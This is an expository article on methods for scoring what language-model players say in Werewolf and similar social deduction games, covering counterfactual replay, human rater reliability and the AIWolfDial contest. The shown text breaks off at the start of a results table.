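# Scoring what language models say in Werewolf and other social deduction games

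## Werewolf and why its speeches have no answer key

Werewolf, also called Mafia, is a party game in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. Dmitry Davidoff created it in 1986 while he was a psychology student at Moscow State University. Like Avalon and Secret Hitler, it is a social deduction game, in which some players have secret roles and the others try to identify them through talk and votes. It needs almost no equipment because nearly everything happens in conversation.

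Werewolf appeals to researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots. It is easy to record who won a game between these models, but much harder to judge a single speech, meaning what a player says publicly in one turn. No authority can grade a speech the way a chess program grades a move or an answer key grades arithmetic. Researchers who grade speeches have measured several different things under the same name.

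### A game with five players

Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *AIWolfDial 2025*, describe a small version of the game used in their annual contest of automatic players. It has one werewolf, one seer, one possessed and two villagers. Each night the seer may inspect one living player and learn whether that player is human or a werewolf. The possessed is a human who wants the werewolf to win. Villagers have no special ability. The seer and the villagers form one faction, meaning they win or lose together, and the werewolf and the possessed form the other.

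Suppose Ana is the seer, Ben the werewolf, Chloe the possessed, and Omar and Eva the villagers. Each player knows only their own role, so Chloe does not know whom she is supposed to help, and Ben knows that one of the others is on his side but not which one.

Before the first day of play, Ana inspects Omar and learns that he is human. In the morning she makes a role claim, which is a public statement that the speaker holds a certain role. She says that she is the seer and that Omar is safe. Ben answers that he is the real seer and that he inspected Ana and found a werewolf. One of them must be lying, and Omar and Eva cannot tell which. After more talk, all five vote. Chloe has guessed that Ben is the werewolf and votes with him against Ana. Eva believes Ben and also votes against Ana. Ana is voted out, three to two, and nobody learns her role.

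That night Ben kills Omar. Three players remain on the second day, and Chloe announces that she is the possessed and asks Ben to vote with her. They vote Eva out two to one, and the werewolf's side wins. If the players had voted Ben out on either day, the villagers' side would have won immediately. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (2026) likewise states that the human team wins by eliminating the werewolf and the werewolf team wins if the werewolf survives.

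Larger versions add players and roles. A common research version has seven players: two werewolves who know each other, a seer, three villagers, and a guard who can protect one player each night.

### How a language model takes a seat

A program, usually called an agent, connects the language model to the game. When a player's turn comes, the agent assembles a prompt, the text that the model receives as input, and the model returns a speech. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces the prompt to four ingredients: the rules, the public state of the game (who is out, how people voted), everything said so far, and the player's hidden role. In practice, prompts often contain more. The template in *Beyond What to Say* (2026) has slots for a character name, the role, the player's current strategic situation, guidelines for playing that role, a speaking style, a private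 thought for the speech to express, and the day's conversation.

In the contest that Kano and colleagues run, a central server relays speeches between the agents. An agent may speak up to four times a day, in at most 125 characters each time, or 250 if it addresses another player by name. The server shuffles the speaking order every turn and treats an agent that takes longer than a minute as silent. After the discussion, each agent votes, and at night the werewolf chooses a victim and the seer chooses someone to inspect.

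A model's speech can differ from its vote, and either can differ from what the model reports when a researcher questions it privately. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) questioned copies of the agents after every public message, so that neither questions nor answers entered the game. In 176 of 204 cases from one batch of games, the agents voted for the suspect they had just ranked highest. One agent, playing as Gray, correctly reported in private that Logan was Mafia and Bailey was a villager, then voted for Bailey.

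Most of this research uses self-play, games in which every player is a language model. Self-play is inexpensive, and researchers can save a game and restart it at any point. As a result, most of what they know about the effect of a speech is its effect on other language models.

### Five obstacles to grading a speech

The speaker's secret role changes what counts as a good speech. For example, "I am the seer, and Omar is human" is a report when Ana says it, but a lie that might win him Omar's trust when Ben does. Eva, a plain villager, would mislead her own side by saying it, but skilled human players do this on purpose because it makes the real seer harder for the werewolf to identify. Kano and colleagues describe a contest agent that copies this tactic.

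A player's role also affects what they have to talk about. The seer has inspections to report, while an ordinary villager has only opinions. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the language of wolves and their opponents in 150 twelve-player games in Chinese. Because the seer always belongs to the good side, a raw comparison of the two factions partly picks up the topics that go with each role. The paper's main comparison therefore excluded every speech by a player with a special role, which left 1,394 speeches by ordinary wolves and 1,791 by ordinary villagers. Roles also make speeches hard to grade. Without knowing the speaker's role, a grader cannot tell what a speech was for, but knowing it gives the grader information the listeners lacked and may make a lie seem clumsier than it did to them.

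Whether a speech is true does not determine whether it is good play, either. Ben's accusation of Ana was false, and it won him the first vote. Such accusations are a standard move. The werewolf agent in *Enhancing Consistency* guesses from the opening small talk who the true seer is, then reports that player as the werewolf. The contest criteria reproduced in *Beyond What to Say* permit lies and contradictions that serve the speaker's role. True statements can also be bad play. Chloe's confession won the game on the second day, but on the first day it would have given her three remaining opponents reason to ignore her and left Ben without cover. Cui and colleagues point out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so checking speeches against the facts would not even separate wolves from villagers.

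Ana also had several good options. She could have announced her result at once, waited for a false seer to commit to a story before exposing it, or asked Ben a question he would struggle to answer. A strong player might defend any of these, and each could be worded in many ways. Zhang, Ye and colleagues call the number of possible utterances essentially infinite. An answer key with one correct speech would mark the other good ones wrong. WereAlign, the method Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Beyond Survival* to turn human games into multiple-choice questions, has the same problem.

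In a small experiment in *MafiaScope*, Karpov and colleagues stopped a game just before a player called Dana cast a vote, replaced Dana's utterance with each of 19 alternatives, and let the game continue from each one. The Mafia won with the original utterance, but the villagers won with three of the alternatives. The experiment shows that a recorded speech is one of many a player might have made, and that the game may have gone differently after several of the others. It cannot show which wording was best, because some alternatives also changed Dana's vote and each version ran only once.

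The audience matters as much as the words, and the evidence for this is firmer. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player games in which one player suspected or accused another. They showed the messages to 40 configurations of openly downloadable models, each playing on the village side. Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Afterwards, it rated how far the message had changed each belief, again from −3 to +3, where positive numbers meant more suspicion.

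Accusations generally worked. When the listener trusted the accuser, suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 on average if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf, so a trusted wolf did as well as a trusted villager. When the listener distrusted a wolf, the same kind of speech could help or hurt the wolf, depending on the size of the model listening. Among the smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), suspicion of the target still rose by 0.30 and suspicion of the accuser fell by 0.56. Among models with 30 billion or more, suspicion of the target fell by 0.12 and suspicion of the accuser rose by 0.47.

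The models reported beliefs rather than casting votes, and each saw its own earlier rating when giving the second, which may have anchored it. The study also left out the leading closed models. Still, the results depended heavily on the listener, and this dependence also appears outside Werewolf. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that human persuaders and o3, an older OpenAI model, both succeeded significantly more often with human targets than with a "rational bot" that updated its preferences only on the information the persuader disclosed. The human targets were more cooperative and could change their values as well as their beliefs.

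Finally, the result comes only at the end of the game and is shared by a whole team. Under the contest's limits, a five-player game that runs for two days can contain 32 speeches, 20 on the first day and 12 on the second, and the winning side's identity does not show which speeches mattered. A player may win despite poor decisions because of strong teammates, as Song and colleagues note, and a werewolf may survive by doing little more than echoing everyone else. Losses are just as ambiguous. From the result alone, Gray's misplaced vote would look like a failure to work out who the Mafia were.

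Game results carry little information about how well a model played, as one attempt to train on them shows. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 when its side won and 0 when it lost. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but fell to about 0.38 by the end of training. They had more success rewarding models for naming the hidden wolves from a transcript, a narrower task on which one model with 7 billion parameters improved from about 0.46 to 0.65. All the models were small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones might learn more from results alone. But the researchers' explanation fits the structure of the game: a win depends on reading other players, speaking, voting and everyone else's responses, and the reward combines all of these into a single number.

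### What a speech is worth

In principle, none of this prevents a definition. Zhang, Ye and colleagues start from a player's probability of winning from a given point in the game. The best utterance is the one that makes this probability as high as possible, averaged over everything the remaining speakers might say and the vote that might follow. From there it is a short step to the value of a speech: the speaker's chance of winning after the speech, minus the chance after a neutral speech at the same moment, with the listeners held fixed. In symbols, with *u* for the speech, *u₀* for the neutral one and *L* for the listeners:

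value(*u*, *L*) = P(win | *u*, *L*) − P(win | *u₀*, *L*)

Ben's false seer claim can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose the werewolf's side wins 80% of the time if the first vote removes Ana, 50% if it removes Chloe, Omar or Eva, and never if it removes Ben. Ben can either give a neutral speech, "I have nothing to report yet," or claim to be the seer and accuse Ana.

| Listeners | Ben's speech | Ana voted out | Ben voted out | Another player voted out | Werewolf's side wins |
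|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | Neutral | 20% | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| Trusting | False seer claim | 60% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| Sceptical | Neutral | 20% | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| Sceptical | False seer claim | 10% | 60% | 30% | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For the false claim made to trusting listeners, it is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.63. The same speech, word for word, is therefore worth 63 − 41 = +22 percentage points with trusting listeners and 23 − 41 = −18 points with sceptical ones.

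Ben does not know whether his listeners are trusting. If he puts the probability that they are at *p*, the claim gains him 22*p* − 18(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 0.45. So he should make the claim if he thinks the table is probably trusting, although even if it is, he still loses 37% of the time after making it.

Measuring such a value requires counterfactual replay, which means restarting a saved game with one speech changed. This has to be done many times because language models do not respond identically on every run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured this variation in seven-player games. When they replayed a day without rewriting anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game. Statistical tests conventionally use a 5% threshold for false alarms and an 80% chance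 of detecting a real difference. By those standards, telling a 63% chance of winning from a 41% chance takes nearly 80 replays of each speech, and detecting a five-point gain over 41% takes about 1,500.

The grader also has to choose the neutral speech that serves as the baseline. "I have nothing to report yet" may pass unnoticed early in the day and look evasive an hour later, and a weaker baseline makes every other speech look better. The definition gives the grader a target, but each score applies only to the audience and baseline used to measure it.

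### Four things a score may mean

Few published scores work anything like this. When a paper reports that a model speaks well in Werewolf, its score may measure any of four qualities.

Fluency is the most visible quality of a speech. A speech is fluent if it reads naturally and fits the conversation. It is consistent if it agrees with the speaker's earlier statements, the public record and the speaker's own votes. It is strategically sound if it was a good choice for the speaker's side, given what the speaker could know at the time. Its effect on others is whether it changed what the listeners believed or did.

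Ben's claim can score high on one measure and low on another. "I am the seer, I checked Ana, she is the werewolf" is fluent. It is consistent unless Ben said earlier that he was a villager. Given the invented numbers, it is sound if he had good reason to think the other players were trusting. Its effect depends on whether Eva believed him. A speech can also have a large effect that badly hurts the speaker's own side, as when a villager persuades everyone to eliminate the real seer.

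Li and colleagues tested whether the style of a speech changes its effect. They rewrote players' speeches in plainer or richer English while preserving the content, then replayed the day. Two of the researchers, judging independently and blind, identified the plainer version in all 14 plain-rich pairs. A similar experiment varied politeness. Over 30 games and 4,335 replays, neither kind of rewriting changed how much the other players trusted the speaker, and no effect on votes or night actions survived statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, the largest effect was that about 4 percentage points more of the other players' votes changed. A score for polish would therefore have been of very little use for predicting a speech's influence on these players. All of them ran on one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, and people may respond to style where it did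 not. There may also be an effect too small for 30 games to reveal.

Rating forms often combine several of these qualities. *Enhancing Consistency* assesses whether utterances are natural, suit the context and avoid contradiction, whether votes and other actions fit the dialogue, and whether the character is varied and recognisable. These criteria cover fluency, consistency and characterisation, but not whether the speech was a good move. Song and colleagues discuss earlier raters who judged logical consistency, soundness of reasoning, informativeness and persuasiveness, which cover three of the four qualities. An average over such a form is hard to interpret because a model can raise it by improving whichever item is easiest.

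### Reliability and validity

Reliability, a term from measurement theory, helps in judging any of these scores. It is how far repeated or independent measurements agree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes one form, the stability of scores over time, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes another, the consistency of scoring between raters. If two people independently give Ben's speech four out of five, that is a sign of reliability.

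Validity is how well a measurement captures the thing it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, call a benchmark valid to the degree that its score supports claims about the ability in question. If both people gave Ben four out of five for his good grammar, their score is not a valid measure of strategy, even though they agree.

High agreement among annotators is therefore less reassuring than it may appear. In the Chinese games, three annotators rated 392 speeches on six qualities, including emotional overload and excessive self-defence. Their agreement ranged from 0.867 to 0.958, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But Cui and colleagues state that their labels are not validated psychological scales, and that the figures describe agreement on the chosen scoring guide. The figures show that the annotators had learned to apply the same definitions, but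 not whether those definitions identify anything important about wolves.

The wider field has the same weakness. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

If a Werewolf speech score is supposed to reflect influence, it should rise and fall with a separate measure of influence, such as the number of votes that change when a replay removes the speech. It should also stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. A researcher could take Ben's claim, have someone improve only the English, and give both versions to the same raters. If the polished version gets a clearly higher mark for strategy, the raters' strategy marks reflect the quality of the prose.

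## Ratings by human evaluators

The most direct way to grade a speech is to ask people who know the game. Researchers have done this since language models began to play Werewolf, usually with about ten raters. The early studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their rankings are outdated. Their methods still matter because critics of human ratings cite them.

### Five systems in the same seat

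Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) carried out the most thorough early evaluation in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*. Their nine-player game has three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. The witch has one potion that saves a player and one that kills, and the hunter can usually shoot someone when leaving the game.

The researchers wanted to test the Thinker, a separate network that decides what a speech should convey, such as a claim to be the seer and an accusation against Player 3. A language model then puts that decision into words. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twice each, once with the Thinker and once alone, working from summaries of the earlier speeches. The fifth system combined the Thinker with a small model of 6 billion parameters that they had trained further on speeches by human players.

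The researchers took about 400 speaking turns from 300 games between people. At each turn, five systems received the same game history and wrote a speech for the same player, so none had an easier role or situation than the others. This produced about 2,000 speeches. Ten evaluators who knew Werewolf well ranked the five speeches for each turn, seeing them in random order and without the systems' names.

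The evaluators applied three criteria in strict order of priority. The first was legality, meaning that the speech had no obvious logical error and did not conflict with the rules. The second was reasonableness. For example, a seer should report the last inspection correctly, and a werewolf should use a sensible strategy to hide its identity. The third was style, including jargon and wordiness. Good style therefore could not make up for a blunder, as it can when ratings on separate items are averaged. The instructions also told evaluators to ignore whether the speaker's guesses about other players were right, so a villager who reasoned well was not marked down for suspecting the wrong person.

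A speech with an obvious error received −1 and no rank. The evaluators ranked the others from 1, the best, without ties. "I am a Werewolf" heads the list of sample errors, which also includes a seer who claims to have poisoned someone and a player who calls Player 3 good and then proposes voting him out. The share of speeches free of such errors varied enormously by role:

| System | All roles | Villagers | Werewolves |
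|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 68.0% | 93.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with Thinker | 75.4% | 98.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4 alone | 86.3% | 96.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with Thinker | 98.7% | 100% | 96.2% |
| Small model with Thinker | 96.9% | 97.5% | 96.2% |

Adding the Thinker raised both GPT models in the overall rankings, and the small model with the Thinker beat GPT-4 alone. The systems differed least as villagers and most as werewolves. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap among werewolves mainly to speeches that revealed the speaker's role. For werewolves, the evaluation therefore largely tested whether systems avoided such blunders, and it is less useful for judging which of two competent lies is better.

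The penalty has two side effects. It makes a system's rank depend on how many others failed. If two of the five speeches receive −1, the weakest of the remaining three ranks third, although it would have ranked lower if the other two had been mediocre. The penalty also suits some versions of the game better than others. The nine-player game has no possessed, so a werewolf has little reason to confess. But on the second day of the five-player game in the previous section, Ben could have won by saying "I am the werewolf", because Chloe would have known whom to join, and that speech would have received −1.

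An AI player can avoid blunders and still fail to fool people. In separate games, 13 human players took turns joining eight AI players that used the two strongest systems. The humans often found the AI werewolves suspicious, typically because the werewolves acted as a group and all voted for the same player. Someone who rates one speech at a time cannot see that pattern.

The evaluators almost certainly knew the players' roles, because otherwise they could not have judged whether a seer had reported correctly or a werewolf had disguised itself well. Wu and colleagues do not say how many evaluators ranked each turn, and their account of the evaluation gives no figure for how closely the evaluators agreed. They thank twelve people by name for evaluating speeches and online games, and also thank two of them for discussing the work, so some evaluators may have been close to the project. The random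 order partly protects against favouritism if the evaluators could not recognise the Thinker's speeches.

### Reasonable, trustworthy or deceptive

A year earlier, *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had used a much simpler test. Seven copies of GPT-3.5 played with a long prompt that contained recent messages, a summary of the situation and advice from past games. To test whether each part was necessary, the researchers removed one at a time, sampled 50 responses and had an annotator mark each response as reasonable or not. Unreasonable responses included those that invented facts, forgot a role another player had revealed, or chose actions that made no sense. The full prompt produced the largest share of reasonable responses. The paper mentions only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be checked.

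Later papers more often cite Xu and colleagues for reporting trust, confrontation, camouflage and leadership in the games. These were the researchers' own interpretations of the transcripts. To record trust, they filled in a seven-by-seven table, marking a cell whenever one player's speech showed trust in another.

False statements are hard to rate, as Xu and colleagues' examples of camouflage show. In one, a seer had learned from an inspection that Player 1 was a werewolf, but told the others that Player 1 seemed suspicious for having talked so much. The seer could not have heard any such talk during the night. Xu and colleagues count the speech as camouflage because it passed on a warning without exposing the seer. An annotator who did not know the speaker's role could just as well have marked it unreasonable for inventing a fact.

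*Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) also used human judgements, but of players' roles rather than of speeches. Eight students with Werewolf experience each played five games with six model players. Before acting, a player guessed the role of each other player and gave a confidence from 5 to 10. Du and Zhang converted each guess into a trust score, which was 11 − *c* if a player on the village side guessed "werewolf" with confidence *c*, and *c* otherwise. At the lowest confidence, this oddly gives a higher trust score for a guess of "werewolf" (6) than for a guess of "villager" (5).

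One model player in each game was the sheriff, who chose the speaking order and closed the discussion with a summary. The students trusted the sheriff 1.34 times as much as the other players. Yet the measure of how often the summary persuaded someone to switch to the sheriff's vote was only 0.083, compared with 0.126 in games among models. People can evidently rate a speaker as trustworthy without following the speaker's recommendation. In interviews afterwards, all the students said that the models were easy to recognise because they kept urging others to share information and did not analyse the game themselves.

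Unlike outside evaluators, these students heard the speeches as players who did not know the hidden roles and wanted to win. But they scored each player's whole conduct, including votes, so their scores cannot be traced to a particular speech.

In *An Implementation of Werewolf Agent That does not Truly Trust LLMs* (Sato, Ozaki and Yokoyama, 2024), ten volunteers compared a plain language model with an agent built on the same model. The agent gave the model a character, such as a princess or a speaker of the Kansai dialect, and replaced its words with a prepared template at critical moments. Most of the volunteers came from the researchers' laboratories, and all were in their twenties. Two were experts at the game, three were intermediate, four had some experience and one had never played. They read the last few messages and rated both continuations from 1 to 5 without knowing which came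 from the new agent, although the characters must have made the two styles easy to tell apart.

The agent scored higher for individuality (4.54 against 2.52), interest (3.72 against 2.46) and bringing a discussion to a close (3.90 against 2.90). It scored lower for natural grammar (3.60 against 4.28), partly because one character spoke like a small child. The lower grammar score shows that the raters did not simply give the more entertaining agent higher marks for everything.

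The largest gap was in "deceiving", where the agent averaged 4.00 and the plain model 1.95. Each average comes from 20 ratings, with ten raters judging two test situations. The raters learned that the seer had declared the speaker a werewolf. In the paper's example, the plain model has the speaker deny the charge and ask the others to believe the denial. The template has the speaker claim to be the real seer and accuse the accuser, as Ben did to Ana. The raters scored the counterclaim as more deceptive.

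The description of the situation implied that the speaker was guilty, so the raters probably knew they were reading a lie. A high mark shows that they recognised a proper Werewolf lie, which is some evidence of sound strategy, but it does not show that a listener would have believed the lie. An expert who has seen the same counterclaim in dozens of games might also mean something different by "deceptive enough" than someone who has never played. All ten people rated the same material, so Sato and colleagues could have calculated the agreement between them, but their table of results lists only averages.

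### Tighter controls in 2026

The experiment on utterance timing in *Beyond What to Say* (October 2026) was more careful in several ways. The researchers built an agent that generates private thoughts during the conversation, scores each from 1 to 5, and speaks only if the best one scores high enough. They compared it with a simpler agent that answers when another player addresses it, stays quiet when someone else should answer, and otherwise speaks 30% of the time.

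Ten crowdworkers took a seven-question test on the rules and roles, repeating it until they answered every question correctly. Each then watched six games in Japanese, three from one system followed by three from the other. The researchers varied which system came first because raters may become stricter or more tired as they go. They also replayed each game as an animated chat so that raters experienced the pauses, which a printed transcript would have hidden. The raters knew that all the players were AI agents, which may have affected how human the dialogue seemed.

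After each game, the evaluators rated it on six dimensions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their instructions were to judge the quality of the dialogue, not the strategy.

| Dimension | New agent | Simpler agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles human conversation | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Coherent discussion | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Players engaged | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Well-timed speech and silence | 3.9 | 3.3 |
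| Players took the initiative | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Players adapted to others | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The new agent had the higher average on all six, but none of the differences was statistically significant (the lowest p-value was 0.121, for engagement). When the raters compared the two sets of games overall, four preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the new one and three called it a tie. Their comments may explain why their preferences didn't match the averages. Some praised the new agent's arguments as more concrete, but the most common complaint was that players ignored direct questions. The researchers blame the new agent's slowness, since it calls the language model five times before speaking and the simpler agent calls it twice.

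The study was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers correctly averaged each person's ratings before comparing the systems, which left ten pairs of numbers. With ten pairs, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as large as the standard deviation of the ten differences, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not measure agreement between raters, because only one person rated each game. A comprehension test shows that raters know the rules, but they could still give the same game different marks.

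### Are the ratings inconsistent?

Song and colleagues proposed their multiple-choice method in October 2025 partly because they consider human ratings "subjective and inconsistent". They cite Wu and colleagues and Du and Zhang as examples. They also say that Xu and colleagues had annotators assess trust, confrontation and deception, and they conclude that such evaluations cannot rigorously capture what a model can do.

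The charge that these ratings are subjective is correct, since they all depend on a person's judgement. The charge that they are also inconsistent concerns their reliability, and checking it requires at least two ratings of the same thing.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Knowledge of roles | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10 people who knew the game | About 2,000 speeches, ranked in fives | Almost certainly full | No figure given |
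| Xu and colleagues | 1 annotator | 50 sampled responses | Not stated | Not measurable |
| Du and Zhang | 8 students | Trust in other players | Only what their own role revealed | Not measurable: each played separate games |
| Sato and colleagues | 10 volunteers | Paired utterances on five scales | Implied in the deception test | Averages only |
| *Beyond What to Say* | 10 crowdworkers | 60 whole games on six scales | Not stated | Not measurable: one rater per game |

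None of the three papers that Song and colleagues cite measured disagreement between human raters. The nearest figure is in Du and Zhang, where the students' trust scores correlated only weakly, at 0.233, with those of the model players in the same games. But that figure compares people with models, and players with different roles have good reason to disagree because they have different information. Song and colleagues give no figure of their own when they claim that human raters are inconsistent, so they have assumed it.

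They also describe some earlier work loosely. They cite Wu and colleagues for the ratings of persuasiveness and three other qualities mentioned in the previous section, but Wu and colleagues' evaluators ranked speeches by legality, reasonableness and style. Du and Zhang's students rated players, and Xu and colleagues observed the behaviours they reported themselves. The reliability of these studies is unknown, which is a fair criticism of them.

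Human raters have agreed well where researchers have measured their agreement. The high agreement that Cui and colleagues found, described in the previous section, came from three annotators who knew the game, followed a fixed scoring guide and did not see roles or model names. *Lies We Can See* (2026), on impostor agents in a simulated physical world, reports an agreement of 0.792 between two people who annotated the agents' deception. A second person's annotations were available for only 20 agents in 10 matches, so the figure is imprecise, but it is far higher than careless or arbitrary labelling would produce.

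That figure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most when evaluators choose the same answer most of the time. Suppose two evaluators each mark 96% of werewolf speeches as legal, about the rate for the best systems in Wu and colleagues. If they assigned those marks at random, they would still agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or 92%, of the speeches. If they actually agreed on 96%, raw agreement would look high, but kappa would be only (0.96 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about 0.5. A study that reported only the raw percentage could hide serious disagreement about the few speeches that contain errors.

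Even if individual raters disagree a good deal, their average can be dependable. If the ratings of any two people correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average over *k* people is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the scores of any two raters correlate at 0.4, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. Sato and colleagues' averages may be this stable, since all ten people rated every item. Under the same assumption, a single rating per game, as in *Beyond What to Say*, would have a reliability of 0.4. Averaging removes only the disagreements that cancel out, so if every rater prefers polished prose, the average will still reflect that preference, however many raters there are.

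### Judging a lie

A further problem with rating deception is that people are poor at telling lies from truth. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges, reports an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges worked in real time, without special aids or training, and correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

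Suppose Ben claims to be the seer, and Eva judges his claim with this accuracy. She knows only that either he or Ana is lying, so she starts by putting the chance that Ben is lying at 50%. People recognize lies at a rate of 0.47 and mistake true statements for lies at a rate of 0.39. If Ben strikes her as a liar, the chance rises to 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.39), or about 55%, so her impression barely helps her decide which of them is lying.

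People may also judge deception by the wrong signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis of 66 behavioural cues in 153 samples, found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59. If that carries over to Werewolf, a hesitant truthful speaker will seem more suspicious than a fluent liar, and a model could earn a high mark for deception through fluency alone. The 2006 meta-analysis also found that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as every Werewolf player is, including Ana.

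The 54% figure can't be assumed to apply to Werewolf. Most players can use more than a speaker's manner to judge whether he is lying. They can compare Ben's story with Ana's, check it against the votes and notice when he changes it. They also expect lies, so they may be less inclined to believe speakers. But someone who rates a single speech from a transcript lacks much of that history and can't hear the speaker's voice. In the meta-analysis, people judged lies they could hear more accurately than lies they could only see. The less context a researcher provides, the more raters have to rely on the kind of impressions that the meta-analyses found unreliable.

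### Telling raters the roles

Researchers can tell the raters who the werewolves are so that they don't have to work it out. A rater who knows that Ben is the werewolf can judge whether accusing Ana was a sensible plan, whether it was consistent with what he had said before and whether it protected him. But because Ben can't deceive this rater, the rater has to predict whether he would deceive someone else, and may underrate a lie that fooled Eva.

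A rater who isn't told the roles is in much the same position as Eva and can report a real change in suspicion, but can't judge whether the speech was right for the speaker's role. If this rater finds Ben's claim honest and persuasive, a low mark for "deceiving" would be a sign that the deception worked. A form that asks every rater how deceptive a speech is, without specifying what they know, mixes judging whether the speech suits the role with reporting its effect on the listener.

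A better design would rate a speech's effect and its strategy separately. One group of raters would see only what Eva saw and would report, before and after Ben's speech, how strongly they suspected each player and whom they would vote for. The speech's effect would be the change in those answers. A second group would learn the roles and judge whether the speech was a good choice given what Ben knew at the time. Several people in each group would rate each speech, so that the researchers could calculate agreement separately for effect and strategy. Disagreement about strategy may mean that the scoring guide is vague or that the position had several good moves, but differences in suspicion may only show that people react differently to the same speech, which is part of what the researchers want to measure.

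## The AIWolfDial contest: human and model rankings beside win rates

AIWolfDial is the annual contest whose five-player rules Ana and Ben were following. In 2025 its organisers had people rank the competing agents, had two language models rank them on the same criteria, and counted how often each agent won. If all three methods measured skill at Werewolf, they should have put the agents in roughly the same order.

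### How the criteria developed

The AIWolf project has run contests for automatic players since 2014, some in a simplified artificial language and some in English or Japanese. In 2019, Kano, Aranha and colleagues, in *Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task*, proposed the natural-language game as a test for dialogue systems, reasoning that an inconsistent or vague player would seem unnatural and lose. But they did not use wins to decide which agents were good. Reviewers read the game logs and marked five agents from 1 to 5 on five criteria, which the contest still uses:

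- Naturalness: whether the utterances sound natural.
- Context: whether they fit the conversation.
- Consistency: whether they avoid contradictions.
- Words and actions: whether votes, attacks and inspections match what the agent said.
- Character: whether the agent is expressive, distinctive and true to its profile.

In 2025 the organisers added team play, for larger games only. None of the six criteria asks whether a speech persuaded or deceived anyone.

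The organisers initially decided against counting wins. Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *AIWolfDial 2023*, gave four reasons: they could not run enough games to cover the many combinations of roles, earlier agents had barely understood one another, the point of Werewolf is to have an interesting game and not just to win, and an agent might win without saying anything meaningful. The developers of ChatWolf, one of the entries, noticed that the criteria did not include wins, so they decided to put fluent speech ahead of winning.

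In the 2023 results, an agent called sUper IL had the highest average of the six Japanese-language agents, 4.01 out of 5, even though it chose its votes, inspections and victims at random. The raters gave it 3.55 for matching its actions to its words, the second-highest mark on that criterion. Random votes will sometimes agree with what an agent has said, but it is more likely that the raters overrated the agent's consistency because its dialogue was good.

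A year later, in *AIWolfDial 2024*, Kano, Sahashi and colleagues (2024) began to publish win rates beside the ratings. They noted that the two teams with the most wins in the Japanese games also had the best marks for words and actions. They reported a similar relationship in English, but there the team with the second-highest win rate came fourth of five on that criterion.

### The 2025 design

Eight teams entered the five-player track in 2025, and six of them also entered a new 13-player track. The larger game has three werewolves, who can talk secretly at night, along with a possessed, a seer, a bodyguard, six villagers and a medium, who learns whether an eliminated player was a werewolf. To fill the 13 seats, the organisers asked some teams to enter two or three copies of their agent.

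Four annotators read ten game logs from each track and ranked the players in each game on every criterion. Ten five-player games have 50 seats, so each of the eight teams appeared in only six or seven of the judged games. Kano and colleagues thank members of Kano's laboratory for helping to evaluate the logs, and two of the teams, kanolab-nw and yharada, came from that laboratory. Like most of the earlier studies, they report averages and give no figure for agreement between annotators.

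The two model judges were GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. Each ranked the players in the same ten games and then in all the available games. The prompt gave the judge the complete log, including the hidden roles, the night actions and the winning side. It did not allow ties, so the judge had to rank one player above another even if it rated them equally.

Ranks also don't show how good the agents are overall, because someone always comes first, even in a poor game. When the organisers read the 13-player logs, they found agents that left direct questions unanswered, repeated themselves, and remarked that everyone had been quiet before the day's first turn to speak. Marks out of five could have recorded that the whole field was weak.

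### Good talkers and frequent winners

Watanabe and Kano, who built kanolab-nw, published each team's average rank from the human judges across the five criteria in *Influence of Utterance Impressions on Decision-Making in LLM-to-LLM Discussions* (2025). The table shows those averages beside the model judges' averages, calculated the same way, and the contest's weighted win rates. Lower ranks are better, and the number in brackets is the team's place.

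| Team | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Weighted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
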